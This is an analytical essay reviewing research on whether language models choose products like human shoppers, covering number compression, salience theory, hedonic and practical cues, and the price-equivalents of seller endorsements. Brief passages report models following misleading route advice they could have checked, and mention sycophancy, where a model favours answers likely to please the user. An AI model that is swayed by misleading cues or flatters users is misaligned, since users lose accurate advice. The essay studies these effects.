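There is fairly good evidence that language models represent numbers on a compressed scale, at least for small open models and numbers without a currency sign. The evidence that this scale makes differences between high prices seem smaller to them is much weaker. When Cacioli wrote the quantities as ordinary digits, as shops do with prices, Llama and Qwen picked the larger one 99.9% of the time. A model could still judge a $5 gap to be slight while correctly identifying the lower price, but the compressed scale may have little to do with that judgment. Adjusting Llama's internal values for number size at an early layer changed the probability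 of its answers by about 3 percentage points, four times as much as random adjustments did. The same adjustment had almost no effect at the layer where the logarithmic pattern was strongest.

In *Weber's Law Doesn't Imply Concave Representations or Concave Judgments* (2017), the economist Tom Cunningham objects to the last step because Weber's law is about telling magnitudes apart. Someone who can tell a 1-pound weight from a 1.2-pound weight 90% of the time can also tell 10 pounds from 12 about 90% of the time. Applied literally to money, the law would mean that people are as likely to choose $7 over $8 as to choose $70 over $80. But everyone in the calculator problem knows which price is lower, and they disagree about whether saving $5 is worth a drive.

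Cunningham also shows that Weber's law doesn't require a compressed scale. Suppose a person receives a noisy signal *s* of a value *v*. The signal could be logarithmic with constant noise, *s* = ln *v* + *u*, or linear with noise that grows in proportion to the value, *s* = *v* × *e*. Taking the logarithm of the second equation gives ln *s* = ln *v* + ln *e*, which has the same form as the first, so both signals produce the same pattern of mistakes. This ambiguity is less of a problem for language models, because researchers can examine their stored numbers directly.

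A stronger objection to the argument is that even a compressed scale doesn't imply compressed judgments. If the signal is logarithmic and the person starts with no idea which values are likely, their best estimate in effect undoes the logarithm, so on average it is still proportional to the true value.

Compression can appear when people have prior expectations, because they then pull noisy signals towards what is typical. In Cunningham's example with proportional noise, the average estimate grows as *v*^α, where

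α = σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²).

Here σ_v² is how much the person expects values to vary, and σ_e² is the amount of noise, both on a logarithmic scale. If α is 0.8, the $5 saving seems about 63% as large on the $125 calculator as on the $15 one. The salience formula makes the price about a tenth as salient for the $125 calculator as for the $15 one. A language model that reads digits almost perfectly has very little noise, so its α should be close to 1, with almost no compression.

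Models may still have diminishing sensitivity, since Cunningham's objection shows only that the layout of their stored numbers is poor evidence for it. In an earlier essay on relative thinking, Cunningham argues that many such effects resemble sensible inferences from context. For example, someone who sees a 10,000-kronor banknote may infer that a krona isn't worth much. A model could make the same inference about an unfamiliar currency, so a test should use dollars or state the exchange rate.

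### Percentages and wealth

A simpler explanation is that the model judges savings as percentages of the price. A saving of $5 is 33% of $15 but 4% of $125, and a shopper might drive to another store only for discounts of at least 20%. Shops often advertise discounts as percentages, so the training text contains many examples. The salience formula is hard to distinguish from this rule because it depends on the same percentage. If *p* is the fraction saved and the original price is the reference, salience is *p* / (2 − *p*), which is about 0.2 for 33% off and 0.02 for 4% off.

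A percentage rule ignores how many dollars the discount is worth, while in salience theory the percentage only affects the weight on price, which then multiplies the dollars. Tripling every price while keeping the drive the same would therefore distinguish the two explanations. The result would also help show whether the extra amount a model will pay for a cue at $15 carries over to $125 as the same number of dollars or the same percentage.

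Falling marginal utility, the idea that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, is a separate concept. Economists in the 19th century linked it to Weber's law, but the sociologist Max Weber (not the Weber the law is named after) explained in a 1908 essay that the two have little to do with each other. Falling marginal utility can't explain the calculator problem, because the shopper has the same wealth and the same $140 bill in both versions.

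The table shows how three changes to the $15 calculator problem would affect a shopper's willingness to drive.

| Change | Every dollar counts equally | Percentage rule | Falling marginal utility | Salience theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the jacket's and calculator's prices, still with $5 off the calculator | No change | Less willing | No change | Less willing |
| Triple all prices, so the calculator costs $45, or $30 at the other branch | More willing | No change | More willing | More willing |
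| Give the shopper $10,000 more | No change | No change | Less willing | No change |

Each explanation predicts a different column of answers, so testing all three changes could distinguish them. The original problem makes only the first change, so a model that answers it as people do may just be comparing percentages.

Relative thinking predicts no difference between the two versions based on the listed prices alone, because the price range is $5 in both. But shoppers may expect $125 calculators to vary more in price than $15 ones, and a wider expected range would make $5 count for less. Researchers could control for this by telling the model that every other shop in town charges within $5 of the first shop's price. Relative thinking then predicts that the difference between the versions will disappear, while salience theory and the percentage rule predict that it will remain.

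## Whether context changes the weight on price and quality

Contrast and diminishing sensitivity both depend on the numbers a shopper sees. In the theory Bordalo and colleagues published in 2026, the weights on price and quality can also change with the shopper's situation, even when the numbers stay the same. For example, the same jam can seem like a different kind of purchase in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board than in a plain jar on a supermarket shelf.

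In this theory, a person first matches the problem they face to a category of problems they have solved before. The category then determines how much attention they pay to each attribute. The jam example has two categories. "Buying" contains memories of places like supermarkets, where the person thought mostly about price, and "consuming" contains memories of eating jam at home, where they thought mostly about taste.

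The attribute that matters less in a category gets a weight of α, which is between 0 and 1, and the other gets a weight of 1. If the jam gives *q* dollars' worth of enjoyment and costs *p* dollars, its value is

α*q* − *p* when buying, and *q* − α*p* when consuming.

Suppose the jam is worth $6 to the shopper and costs $5, and α is 0.5. A shopper in the buying category values the purchase at 3 − 5 = −2 and doesn't buy it. A shopper in the consuming category values it at 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and does. A shopper who gave both attributes full weight would also buy it, but would value the purchase at only 1. If the price rose to $7, that shopper would stop buying, while the one in the consuming category would still buy the jam, valuing the purchase at 2.5.

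Past experience affects whether people categorize a situation as buying or consuming. Bordalo and colleagues place each situation on a scale from 0, typical of buying, to 1, typical of consuming. Someone with equal experience of both switches category at 0.5. In the simplest version of their model, someone with 10% more buying experience switches only at 0.85, and someone with over 14% more never switches. They use this to explain why some people who grew up poor still watch prices closely after becoming rich.

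### How categories fit with salience

The older salience function describes bottom-up attention. The 2026 theory combines it with the top-down influence of categories, which comes from memory. In this theory, the weight a shopper gives each attribute is a compromise between the weight the category suggests and the way the page presents that attribute.

In one simple case, the category decides the weight on an attribute if

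(frequency of the category) × (contrast in memory) > (contrast on the page),

and otherwise the attribute's prominence on the page decides it. Suppose buying has a frequency of 2 and remembered prices have a contrast of 1. If the prices on the page have a contrast of 1.5, the category decides, and the shopper attends to price even if the label hides it. If the contrast on the page rises to 3, the shopper attends to price only as far as the page makes it prominent. The contrast term can take several forms, and the 2013 salience function is one of them.

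An experiment that changes only the shopping occasion therefore tests what the theory says about categories. It uses no coloured marks or frames and doesn't compare high prices with low ones, so a failed prediction would not be evidence against contrast, diminishing sensitivity or prominence.

### Five pairs of cues

Johnathan Sun, Yonatan Belinkov and Andrei Shleifer, one of the theory's authors, ran this experiment on 12 language models in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent 100 products, each in five versions from budget to luxury. Each question offers two neighbouring versions of a product, one standard and one premium, and the model answers A or B. One pair is a graphite fishing reel with 3 ball bearings for $29.99 and an aluminium reel with 6 for $69.99. The premium version typically costs 2.2 times as much as the standard one.

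The descriptions name no brands, and the two in each pair are nearly the same length. Similar length matters because, in the hotel experiment by Reusens and colleagues, shortening the description of the hotel club more than halved the club's value to Llama 3.3 70B.

A cue comes before the two options. Each pair of cues suggests either a "hedonic" purchase, made for pleasure, or a "functional" one, made for a practical purpose, a distinction used in marketing research. For a chef's knife, the cues are roughly as follows.

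| What the cue is about | Pleasure | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | The shopper is curious about knives and considering an upgrade | The old knife is worn, and the shopper wants a replacement without overpaying |
| Kind of shop | A specialist page with staff picks and notes on quality | A comparison page sorted by price |
| Source of money | A gift card, with any unspent balance kept | A bank account, with any unspent balance kept |
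| Justification | A small reward after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase, with no reason for a treat |
| Focus | Why the knife would be better to use | How to complete the purchase |

Sun and colleagues intended the cues to change how the purchase feels without changing what either knife is worth. The source of the money fits this aim best, because the shopper keeps the unspent money either way. Other cues fit it less well. Sun and colleagues say the cues never mention price or quality, but their examples include a page "sorted by price" and a shopper who doesn't want to overpay. An assistant could reasonably take these as hints to save money.

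With two orders for each pair of versions, there are 800 basic questions. Each appears once with each of the ten cues and once with no cue beyond "I need a chef's knife" or the equivalent, which makes 8,800 questions. The price sweep repeats these with the premium price multiplied by each of ten factors from 1 to 2, and the quality sweep repeats them with each of five slightly better or worse descriptions of the premium version. In total, there are about 140,000 trials.

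### A higher choice rate without a change in weights

A pleasure cue can make a model choose the premium knife more often in two ways. It can change the weights on price and quality, as the theory predicts (a weight shift), or it can add a bonus to the premium knife without changing either weight (a level shift). Hasan and Trueblood's coloured laptops had a head start, which is something like a level shift.

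Suppose the premium knife is 20 points better in quality and costs $30 more. With a practicality cue, each quality point adds 0.1 to the premium knife's lead in logits and each dollar subtracts 0.1. The lead is then 2 − 3 = −1, and the model chooses the premium knife 27% of the time.

A pleasure cue that adds a bonus of 2 raises the lead to 1 and the choice rate to 73%. A cue that raises the weight on quality to 0.125 and halves the weight on price to 0.05 also gives a lead of 2.5 − 1.5 = 1, and so the same 73%. The two cues produce different choice rates only when the price changes.

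| Cue | Premium choices at first | After a $10 rise in the premium price | Fall in the logit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality | 27% | 12% | 1 |
| Pleasure, level shift | 73% | 50% | 1 |
| Pleasure, weight shift | 73% | 62% | 0.5 |

With a level shift, the price rise lowers the premium knife's choice rate by 23 percentage points under the pleasure cue and by only 15 under the practicality cue, although the weight on price, measured in logits, is the same under both. A researcher who looked only at choice rates might wrongly conclude that the pleasure cue had made the model more sensitive to price.

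Sun and colleagues therefore estimated the weights from logits, using a regression for each sweep. Leaving out the controls for the product pair, the type of cue and the order of the options, it is

logit lead of premium = *b*₁ × pleasure + *b*₂ × log ratio + *b*₃ × pleasure × log ratio,

where "pleasure" is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practicality cue. In the price sweep, the log ratio is the logarithm of the factor that multiplies the premium price. In the quality sweep, it is the logarithm of the premium version's quality score divided by the standard version's.

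The coefficient *b*₁ is the level shift, and *b*₂ is the model's sensitivity to price or quality under a practicality cue. The test depends on the interaction term, *b*₃, which measures how much that sensitivity changes under a pleasure cue. If *b*₂ for price is −2 and *b*₃ is 0.5, the sensitivity to price under a pleasure cue is −1.5. The theory predicts a positive *b*₃ in both sweeps, because pleasure should weaken the negative response to price and strengthen the positive response to quality.

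### More premium choices, but no consistent change in weights

All 12 models chose the premium version more often with pleasure cues than with practicality cues, and on average they chose it more than twice as often. The justification cues had the largest effect, with models choosing the premium version about 3.5 times as often for a treat as for an ordinary purchase. The source of money had the smallest effect, raising the rate by a factor of 1.4.

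Most of the difference came from the practicality cues, which made the models less likely to choose the premium version. Without a cue, the models already leaned towards the premium version, and their choice rate was 2.8 times closer to the rate with pleasure cues than to the rate with practicality cues.

The weights on price and quality followed the theory much less closely. Logits were available for ten models, which gives 50 combinations of a model and a pair of cues.

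| Change under pleasure cues | Share of combinations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, as predicted | 26% | 13 |
| Only one of the two changed as predicted | 62% | 31 |
| More sensitive to price and less sensitive to quality | 12% | 6 |

If sensitivity to price and sensitivity to quality had each moved up or down at random, about 25% of the combinations would have matched the theory on both. Of the 100 individual changes in price or quality sensitivity, 57 went in the predicted direction, a weak tendency at best.

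No model followed the prediction for all five pairs of cues, and none of the pairs had the predicted effect in every model. The pair about the kind of shop had it in 6 of the 10 models, the most of any pair, perhaps because it comes closest to naming the attribute that should matter. But the practical reason for shopping also mentions overpaying, and no model followed the prediction for that pair. Among the focus cues, the one about pleasure made Gemma 27B less sensitive to both price and quality, and Qwen 8B more sensitive to both.

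Every model preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so random answers don't explain this result. Doubling the ratio of the premium price to the standard price cut premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44 points.

### Weights that rise and fall together

The 62% of combinations in the middle row are hard to interpret because logit weights reflect how consistently a model chooses as well as what it prefers. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) estimated these weights for 28 models choosing between real New York hotels. Models with a large weight on price also tended to have a large weight on review scores (correlation 0.55), because a model that chooses consistently has larger weights on every attribute.

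Kireyev therefore uses the ratio of the two weights, which cancels out this overall scale. At a nightly rate of $250, the ratio implies that Gemma2 9B would pay $68 for one more point on a ten-point review scale and Phi-4 Mini would pay $1,071. This willingness to pay was almost uncorrelated with how firmly a model chose.

A cue could likewise make a single model's choices more or less firm. In the example below, both pleasure cues raise the value of quality relative to price, but Sun and colleagues would count each as only half right in their tally.

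| Cue | Sensitivity to price | Sensitivity to quality | Price rise that offsets 1% more quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality | −2 | 4 | about 2% |
| Pleasure, firmer choices | −3 | 9 | about 3% |
| Pleasure, less firm choices | −1 | 3 | about 3% |

Sun and colleagues adjust for scale only between models. They divide each model's logits by the spread of its answers to the questions without cues, and use the same divisor for every cue. A cue that makes the model's choices firmer therefore still changes its sensitivity to both price and quality.

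The paper states the theory's prediction as a rise in the ratio of the quality weight to the price weight. That ratio must have risen in the 13 combinations where both sensitivities moved as predicted and fallen in the 6 where neither did. It could have gone either way in the other 31, and the published percentages don't show how they divide. The trade-off could therefore have moved as predicted in anywhere from 26% to 88% of the combinations. The separate sensitivities are clearly inconsistent, but the case against a shift in the trade-off is much less certain.

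### Evidence that models sort problems into categories

Sun and colleagues also tested the earlier step, in which context determines the category. In the theory, frequent and recent categories have more influence, so the researchers put eight example questions before a test question that had no cue. The examples were about other products and did not include answers, so the model had no earlier choices to copy. On average, seven Gemma and Qwen models chose the premium option 49% of the time when all eight examples had practicality cues and 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure cues.

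The effect is large for cues attached to other purchases, and the theory predicts its direction. But the same effect could also occur if the model responds as though one shopper is asking every question, and someone who has mentioned treats eight times would enjoy a ninth. The result shows that earlier context affects a new choice, but not whether it does so through a category.

In a further test, GPT-5.4 rated how pleasurable or practical each product is. Dish soap and measuring tape scored as the most practical, and watercolour paints and greeting cards as the most pleasurable. The cues had the largest effect on products in between. The theory easily explains this, because shoppers already see dish soap as practical, and mentioning a treat may not change that.

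The ceiling on choice rates could produce the same pattern, though. A cue that adds 2 to the premium option's logit lead raises the choice rate by 46 percentage points if the lead was −1, but by only 4 points if it was 3. If models have strong preferences for the most practical and most pleasurable products, the cues will change choice rates little for those products, even if they change the logits just as much.

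The third test avoids this problem because it measures the change in logits. The cues moved the logits most when the model's choice without a cue was nearly even, and less when it was more lopsided. A fixed bonus for the premium option would have moved them equally in both cases, so the level shift in the knife example doesn't fully describe what the cues do.

However, a shopper can be undecided about the category without being undecided about the product. If a much better knife costs only a dollar more, the choice is easy whether the shopper thinks of it as buying or consuming. Sun and colleagues accept that this is a weaker test, and that other theories also predict that context has more influence when a choice is difficult.

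### Larger models and longer reasoning

Models with more capacity were not consistently less affected by irrelevant context. A smaller effect might be expected if people respond to such context because their attention is limited. Among the Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less affected by the cues than the two smallest, but Gemma 27B was about three times as affected as Gemma 4B. On average, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were also more affected than Qwen 32B.

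GPT-5.4 and Gemini differ from the other models in the main experiment in reasoning as well as size, because only they reasoned before answering. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers reran the four Qwen 3 models in thinking mode, where they write out their reasoning first. Thinking mode didn't reduce the effect of the cues in any of them, and it significantly increased the effect in the 8B and 14B models.

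Reasoning produced the predicted weights for one pair of cues, which described the shopper as focused either on why the knife would be better to use or on how to complete the purchase. All four models changed their sensitivity to both price and quality in the predicted direction, but only in thinking mode. These cues are almost instructions about what to consider, so the result may show only that reasoning helps a model follow a hint. Reasoning had inconsistent effects with the other cues.

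Other studies also show no simple effect of model size. Bini and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, which fits the Gemma results better than the Qwen ones. In Kireyev's hotel choices, more capable models chose more firmly, but capability was unrelated to how they traded price against quality. Asking for step-by-step reasoning, however, reduced the value of a review point in all five models tested this way, from $1,020 to $147 in Phi-4 Mini. That test included no cues about pleasure or practicality, so reasoning can shift the weights by itself.

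### When the user has a reason to care about price

Models can greatly change how much weight they give price and quality when the context gives them a reason. Reusens and colleagues added a description of the user to some of their hotel questions. When the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, and Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o chose it more than 95% of the time.

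The models valued extras far more when the user was on a business trip for a company that was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be comfortable. The table shows how much they would pay per night for access to the hotel club.

| Chooser | No description of the user | Business trip |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | HK$1,874 | HK$9,746 |
| GPT-4o | HK$1,349 | HK$12,730 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HK$849 | HK$92,562 |
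| Hotel guests in an earlier study | HK$437 (all guests) | HK$513 (business guests) |

The most expensive room cost HK$3,200, so Gemini's figure can't be a realistic price for breakfast and cocktails. Willingness to pay becomes enormous when the weight on price is close to zero. Firmer choices alone can't explain the increase, because willingness to pay is a ratio.

Past choices had a similar effect. After three examples in which the user had taken the more expensive room, the value of club access was 6 to 10 times as high as with no information about the user. Unlike the examples in Sun and colleagues' experiment, these included the user's choices, so they were direct evidence of what the user liked.

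None of this supports the theory of categories, because a sensible assistant should give price less weight when someone else is paying. It does show that the models can change how much weight they give price, so a general inability to do that doesn't explain the inconsistent results with milder cues. The models Kim and colleagues tested likewise ignored the price tags on supermarket shelves until the prompt mentioned a tight budget.

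### Do models and people use different mechanisms?

Sun and colleagues conclude that models make decisions through mechanisms distinct from human ones. They argue that a difference in behaviour shows a difference in mechanism, even though similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. Their argument requires that people would change their sensitivity to both price and quality in this experiment, but nobody has given people these questions. The comparison relies instead on the theory and on earlier studies of people that used other products and questions.

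Some of those studies did not measure the weight people put on price and quality. The justification cues come from a study of which kind of good people choose. *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* (Okada, 2005) found that people more readily choose pleasurable goods when the situation lets them justify the choice. Someone might feel entitled to buy chocolates instead of batteries and still be just as sensitive to the price of a knife.

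The focus cues come from a 1998 study by Liberman and Trope, who proposed that people think more abstractly about distant events, and so think more about why to do something than how to do it. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and Ask, 2026) reports that a test of this theory in many laboratories found only limited evidence for its predictions. The test didn't cover how people weigh prices, but its results make the 1998 study a less reliable basis for a human benchmark.

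The best human evidence on the weights themselves is a 2003 study by Wakefield and Inman. As Bordalo and colleagues describe it, people were less sensitive to price when they saw a purchase as pleasurable rather than practical. This supports the half of the prediction about price. If people given the knife questions became less sensitive to price but no more sensitive to quality, they would fall in the same middle row as most of the model results.

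The comparison is also stricter on models than on people. Human studies usually report an average over many people, whereas the 26% figure requires a single model to respond as the theory predicts to a single pair of cues. Averaging is fairer, but the averaged results only partly support the theory. Averaged over all five pairs of cues, 4 of the 10 models showed the predicted pattern, and only the focus cues produced it when results were averaged over all the models.

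The quality scores are another limitation because they come from GPT-5.4. Claude's scores correlate with them at 0.96, but both models' scores could still differ from what shoppers value. A uniform error would matter little, since the test uses the same scores under both kinds of cue. A bigger problem is that a single score combines many parts of quality. A pleasure cue might lead a model to give more weight to how a knife feels in the hand and less to how long the blade lasts. Measured sensitivity to quality could then rise for one product and fall for another, even if the model was responding sensibly to the cue.

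The experiment also covers only one kind of decision, between a standard and a premium version of an everyday product, while the theory is meant to cover gambles, savings and judgments of probability too. The results on weights leave out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose logits aren't available. Seven of the remaining ten models are Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and only two of those seven showed the predicted pattern on average. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, two of the other three, also showed it. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a reason not to assume that results from small open models apply to the larger ones people are more likely to use for shopping.

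## Other explanations: messages, legibility, associations and order

A model can choose a marked product more often without giving extra weight to whatever stands out. It may interpret the mark as a message, such as an endorsement or a hint about what the user wants. The mark may make part of the page easier to read, or it may have good associations in the model's training data. The model may also tend to pick the first option or a certain label, which researchers can mistake for an effect of the mark.

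None of these explanations requires a salience function, and each makes a different prediction. Suppose a restaurant's wine list has a gold frame around the French wine.

| Explanation | The frame should help when | The frame should not help when |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The model takes it as a recommendation | The model knows that the restaurant framed a wine at random |
| Legibility | The rest of the list is hard to read | The whole list is easy to read |
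| Association | Gold suggests quality | The frame is just as visible but has a colour with bad associations |
| Order habit | The framed wine also comes first | The researcher balances the order of the wines |

If the frame works through prominence alone, it should also help in the situations in the last column, as long as it still stands out.

### Putting a price on a message

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured how much sellers' messages are worth to a model, using 113,472 trials on seven models. They used twelve product pairs, six of headphones and six of coffee machines. The two products in each pair had the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, but one description ended with an extra sentence, such as "Recommended by audio experts." The two products carried this sentence equally often and appeared first equally often.

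The researchers then raised the price of the product with the cue by up to 26% and left the other price alone. The price-equivalent is the premium at which the model chooses the product with the cue only half the time. If *S*(*g*) is the share of choices that product gets at a premium of *g*, then

price-equivalent = the smallest *g* for which *S*(*g*) ≤ ½.

For example, if the share is 60% at a premium of 12% and 40% at a premium of 18%, a straight line between the two points gives a price-equivalent of 15%. The table shows results for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that received the full set of cues.

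| Added sentence | Choice rate at equal prices, headphones | Price-equivalent, headphones | Price-equivalent, coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral: a printed serial number on the housing | 99% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Scarcity: only a few left | 95% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Weak social proof: a popular choice | 67% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Strong social proof: best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 100% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
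| Very strong social proof: number one, over 100,000 customers | 100% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Authority: recommended by experts in the product | 100% | 19.8% | 21.6% |
| Gain wording: 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 72% | 22.3% | over 26% |

Five of these sentences are worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price, but their choice rates make them look about equally strong because each won at least 95% of the time at equal prices. On $130 headphones, the neutral sentence is worth about $2.60 and strong social proof about $17.

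A price-equivalent also depends on how sensitive the model is to price. Suppose the cue adds δ to the product's lead in logits and each percentage point of premium subtracts λ. The price-equivalent is then δ/λ, so a cue that adds 2 logits offsets a 10% premium if λ is 0.2, but only a 2% premium if λ is 1.

This explains why expert praise offset a price difference of only 1.6% for Claude Sonnet, even though the model chose the praised product 75% of the time when prices were equal. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, Claude Sonnet chose the more expensive one only 1% of the time. Nova Micro, a small Amazon model, did so 44% of the time. It also kept choosing the product with strong social proof when that product cost more than twice as much as the other, probably more because it was indifferent to price than because of the cue.

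The exact figures are less reliable than the ranking. The price-equivalent of strong social proof ranged from 10% to over 26% across the six pairs of headphones, and the overall figure varied from 10.2% to 17.7% depending on the wording of the instructions.

### Relevance matters more than presence

If the cues worked by drawing attention to a product, any sentence of similar length should be worth about the same. But strong social proof was still worth 10.6% when Buecheler and colleagues put a neutral sentence of similar length on the other card. GPT-4o used the serial-number sentence to break ties, which fits an effect of prominence, but it would pay very little extra for the product that had it.

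Relevance had a large effect too. On a coffee machine, praise from coffee experts was worth 21.6%, but praise from audio experts was worth 1.9%, about as much as the serial number. When prices were equal, Jev, the system that returns a choice instead of text, never chose the coffee machine that audio experts recommended.

Some messages also make models less likely to choose a product. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95% of the time, while Claude Sonnet chose it only 19% of the time. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also reports mixed effects from tags in a mock online shop. In its August 2025 test, an "Overall Pick" tag multiplied the odds of choosing a product by 6.7, while a "Sponsored" tag multiplied them by 0.77 and a scarcity tag by 0.71. Prominence alone doesn't explain why the "Sponsored" and scarcity tags reduced the odds.

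A message should also count for less when the model already has better information. In the basket game, Cherep and colleagues sometimes recommended a basket only after the player had chosen one. Gemini 1.5 Flash took only 13% of these late recommendations, a much lower rate than for early ones. People took late recommendations almost as often as early ones. But models also took some late recommendations for baskets worse than the one they already had.

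These results make messages a rival explanation to salience theory for many of the wording effects. A message changes the model's estimate of how good the product is, while salience changes how much weight the model gives a known attribute. The two can work together, since a model has to attend to an endorsement before it can use it, but attention alone doesn't explain why the endorser's field of expertise matters.

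One result in the price study might favour salience theory. When price was the only difference between the products, GPT-4o's logit lead fell by about 1.1 for each percentage point of premium. With strong social proof it fell by about 0.3, and with the gain wording by about 0.1. A cue that drew attention away from price would weaken the effect of price in this way, whereas an endorsement that only added a fixed bonus would leave it unchanged.

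But pooling the products could also flatten the slope. If GPT-4o switches sharply at 10% for one pair of headphones and at 19% for another, the average of the two curves falls gradually. A better test would estimate the slope separately for each pair.

### Two wordings of one fact

The effect of the gain wording is harder to explain by the information it conveys. One card had "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences give the same return rate, yet GPT-4o put a 22.3% premium on the first for headphones. It put no premium on "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4 shoppers", so it didn't respond to every change of wording.

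A speaker's choice of wording can convey information. A reader might suspect that a seller who mentions returns has a problem with them. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, a paper on human choices, argues that two wordings are equivalent only if a reader can infer nothing useful from the speaker's choice between them. A reader who responds differently to two wordings of the same fact is therefore not necessarily irrational.

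People seem to make such inferences only when they have reason to trust the speaker. In *Friend or Foe?*, Leong and McKenzie (2018) paired 146 students for a game. One student, the speaker, chose between equivalent descriptions, and the other, the listener, used the chosen description to guess a hidden reference point. When both earned a point for a correct guess, the descriptions were informative and listeners used them. When the speaker earned a point only if the listener guessed wrong, listeners no longer drew different conclusions from the two descriptions.

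Researchers could try the same thing with a model by telling it that the wording was chosen by a hostile seller or at random. If the premium disappeared, the model was probably inferring something about the seller, but if it remained, the word "returns" may simply have bad associations. The premium for the gain wording also varied greatly between models. It was zero for Llama 3.3 70B and 7.6% for Claude Sonnet, while Nova Micro still preferred the product with the gain wording at more than double the price.

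### When following a mark is a mistake

People treat the layout of a choice as a message too. In *Choice architecture 2.0*, Krijnen, Tannenbaum and Fox (2018) argue that people often consider what the person who arranged the options believes and intends. A sensible shopper might follow a shop's "our pick" badge for that reason. If marks usually carry information, a model that follows one is not necessarily making a mistake.

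The price-equivalent is useful here because a mark can be informative and still be worth less than the model pays for it. Suppose the headphones marked as a best-seller are the better product in two out of three comparisons, and the better product is worth $30 more. The best-seller is then worth $10 more on average, so always choosing it at equal prices is sensible, but paying $17 extra is not. If sellers add the best-seller mark regardless of quality, it is worth nothing, although following it at equal prices still costs nothing.

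Nobody knows the right premium in the price study. The researchers treated every sentence as true of its product, so "over 10,000 customers" gave the model some real information, though perhaps not much, because both products had the same rating and number of ratings. A premium of 12.9% is therefore evidence of influence, but it doesn't prove that the model made an error.

Following a misleading message is more clearly an error when the model can check it. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, gave three models 96 maps to navigate, with and without advice about the route. Even when the models could see the whole map and all its rewards, misleading advice reduced the success rate of Cohere's Command A by 18.75 percentage points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 13.54. Route advice often deserves some trust, but here the models had the information they needed to find the correct route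 themselves.

A mark can also be a hint about what the user wants. A model might choose the highlighted hotel because the user appears to have highlighted it, not because the hotel appears better. *FramingQA* (2026) makes a related distinction between sycophancy, where a model favors answers likely to please the user, and reasoning from a false assumption in the question. Stating who added the mark and whether the user has seen it would help separate a hint about the user's wishes from evidence about the hotel.

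### Combining cues

Buecheler and colleagues also tested whether the effects of separate cues add up. The three cues were popularity with over 1,000 customers, a recommendation from a store associate, and a notice that only five items were left. They tried all eight combinations on GPT-4o and replaced each missing cue with a neutral sentence, so every description had the same number of sentences.

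They detected no interaction between the cues, which is consistent with their effects adding together. But they used only six pairs of products, so moderate interactions remain possible. For authority and scarcity, for example, the estimated interaction was 4.4 percentage points of price, with a 95% interval from −5.9 to 14.6.

If the cues are independent pieces of evidence, the message explanation predicts that their effects add, because independent evidence adds in log odds, the scale that logits use. The 2025 model from Bordalo's group predicts that emphasizing one feature has less effect when another already has the chooser's attention. The additive result therefore counts slightly against an explanation based on prominence, though that model was not designed for sentences of this kind.

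Addition doesn't show that the cues are messages, because cues with no relevant information can add up too. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, put lists of animals, stories with typos and other irrelevant text before questions such as whether the model preferred 5 or 7. For each model and type of cue, they tried 12,000 random prompts and fitted the formula

log odds of one answer = constant + Σ (effect of each piece of text).

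The formula typically explained about 75% of the variation in prompts not used to fit it. When the pieces with the largest effects in one direction were combined, Qwen2.5-14B answered 7 with a probability of 99.3% for one list of ten animals, and 5 with the same probability for another. Ten cues that each add just 0.5 to the log odds can raise a probability from 50% to 99.3%.

The researchers searched for these extreme lists, and a typical list has a much smaller effect. But the result means that a model can respond strongly to a page on which nothing stands out. This is hard to call salience in Bordalo and colleagues' sense, because a slightly different wording or a misspelt word in a dull story can contribute to the effect without being conspicuous.

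### When a mark makes text easier to read

Legibility matters mainly for models that work from screenshots. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested four small open vision-language models on 100 reading questions. They turned each question and its passage into a picture, with one phrase in black and the rest of the text in grey. The black phrase was either the correct answer or a wrong word with a related meaning.

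As the surrounding text became fainter, two of the models included the decoy in their answers more often. The rate rose from 24% to 36% in IDEFICS2-8B and from 19% to 25% in LLaVA-Vicuna-7B. It stayed between 24% and 27% in LLaVA-Mistral-7B and between 4% and 6% in Qwen2-VL-7B.

The first figure for each model is better seen as a starting point than as an effect of highlighting, because at the darkest grey the whole passage was nearly black and the decoy hardly stood out. IDEFICS2-8B started at 24%, and the contrast added about 12 points.

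The models that copied the decoy most also read the passages very poorly. They scored about 0.05 on a 0-to-1 measure of how closely an answer matches the correct words, against 0.745 for Qwen2-VL-7B, the only model that read the passages well. Highlighting the correct answer by printing it in black raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score to 0.828, while highlighting the decoy in the same way lowered it only to 0.738.

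Legibility could explain why prominence has an effect. In the formula from Bordalo and colleagues' review, a hidden attribute counts only to the extent that it comes to mind. A price in pale grey may be hidden from a model in practice, and printing it in black would make it count. The model could respond this way without giving price too much weight, because a perfectly rational shopper also needs to read the price.

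If a price is already readable, making it larger or redder should have no effect through legibility, but under salience theory the price's weight in the choice could keep rising. Legibility probably doesn't explain any effect of the yellow frame on the supermarket shelf, because the frame didn't make the product's label clearer. It also can't explain any effect of the added sentences in the price study's main tests, because those models received plain text.

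### Associations of colours and pictures

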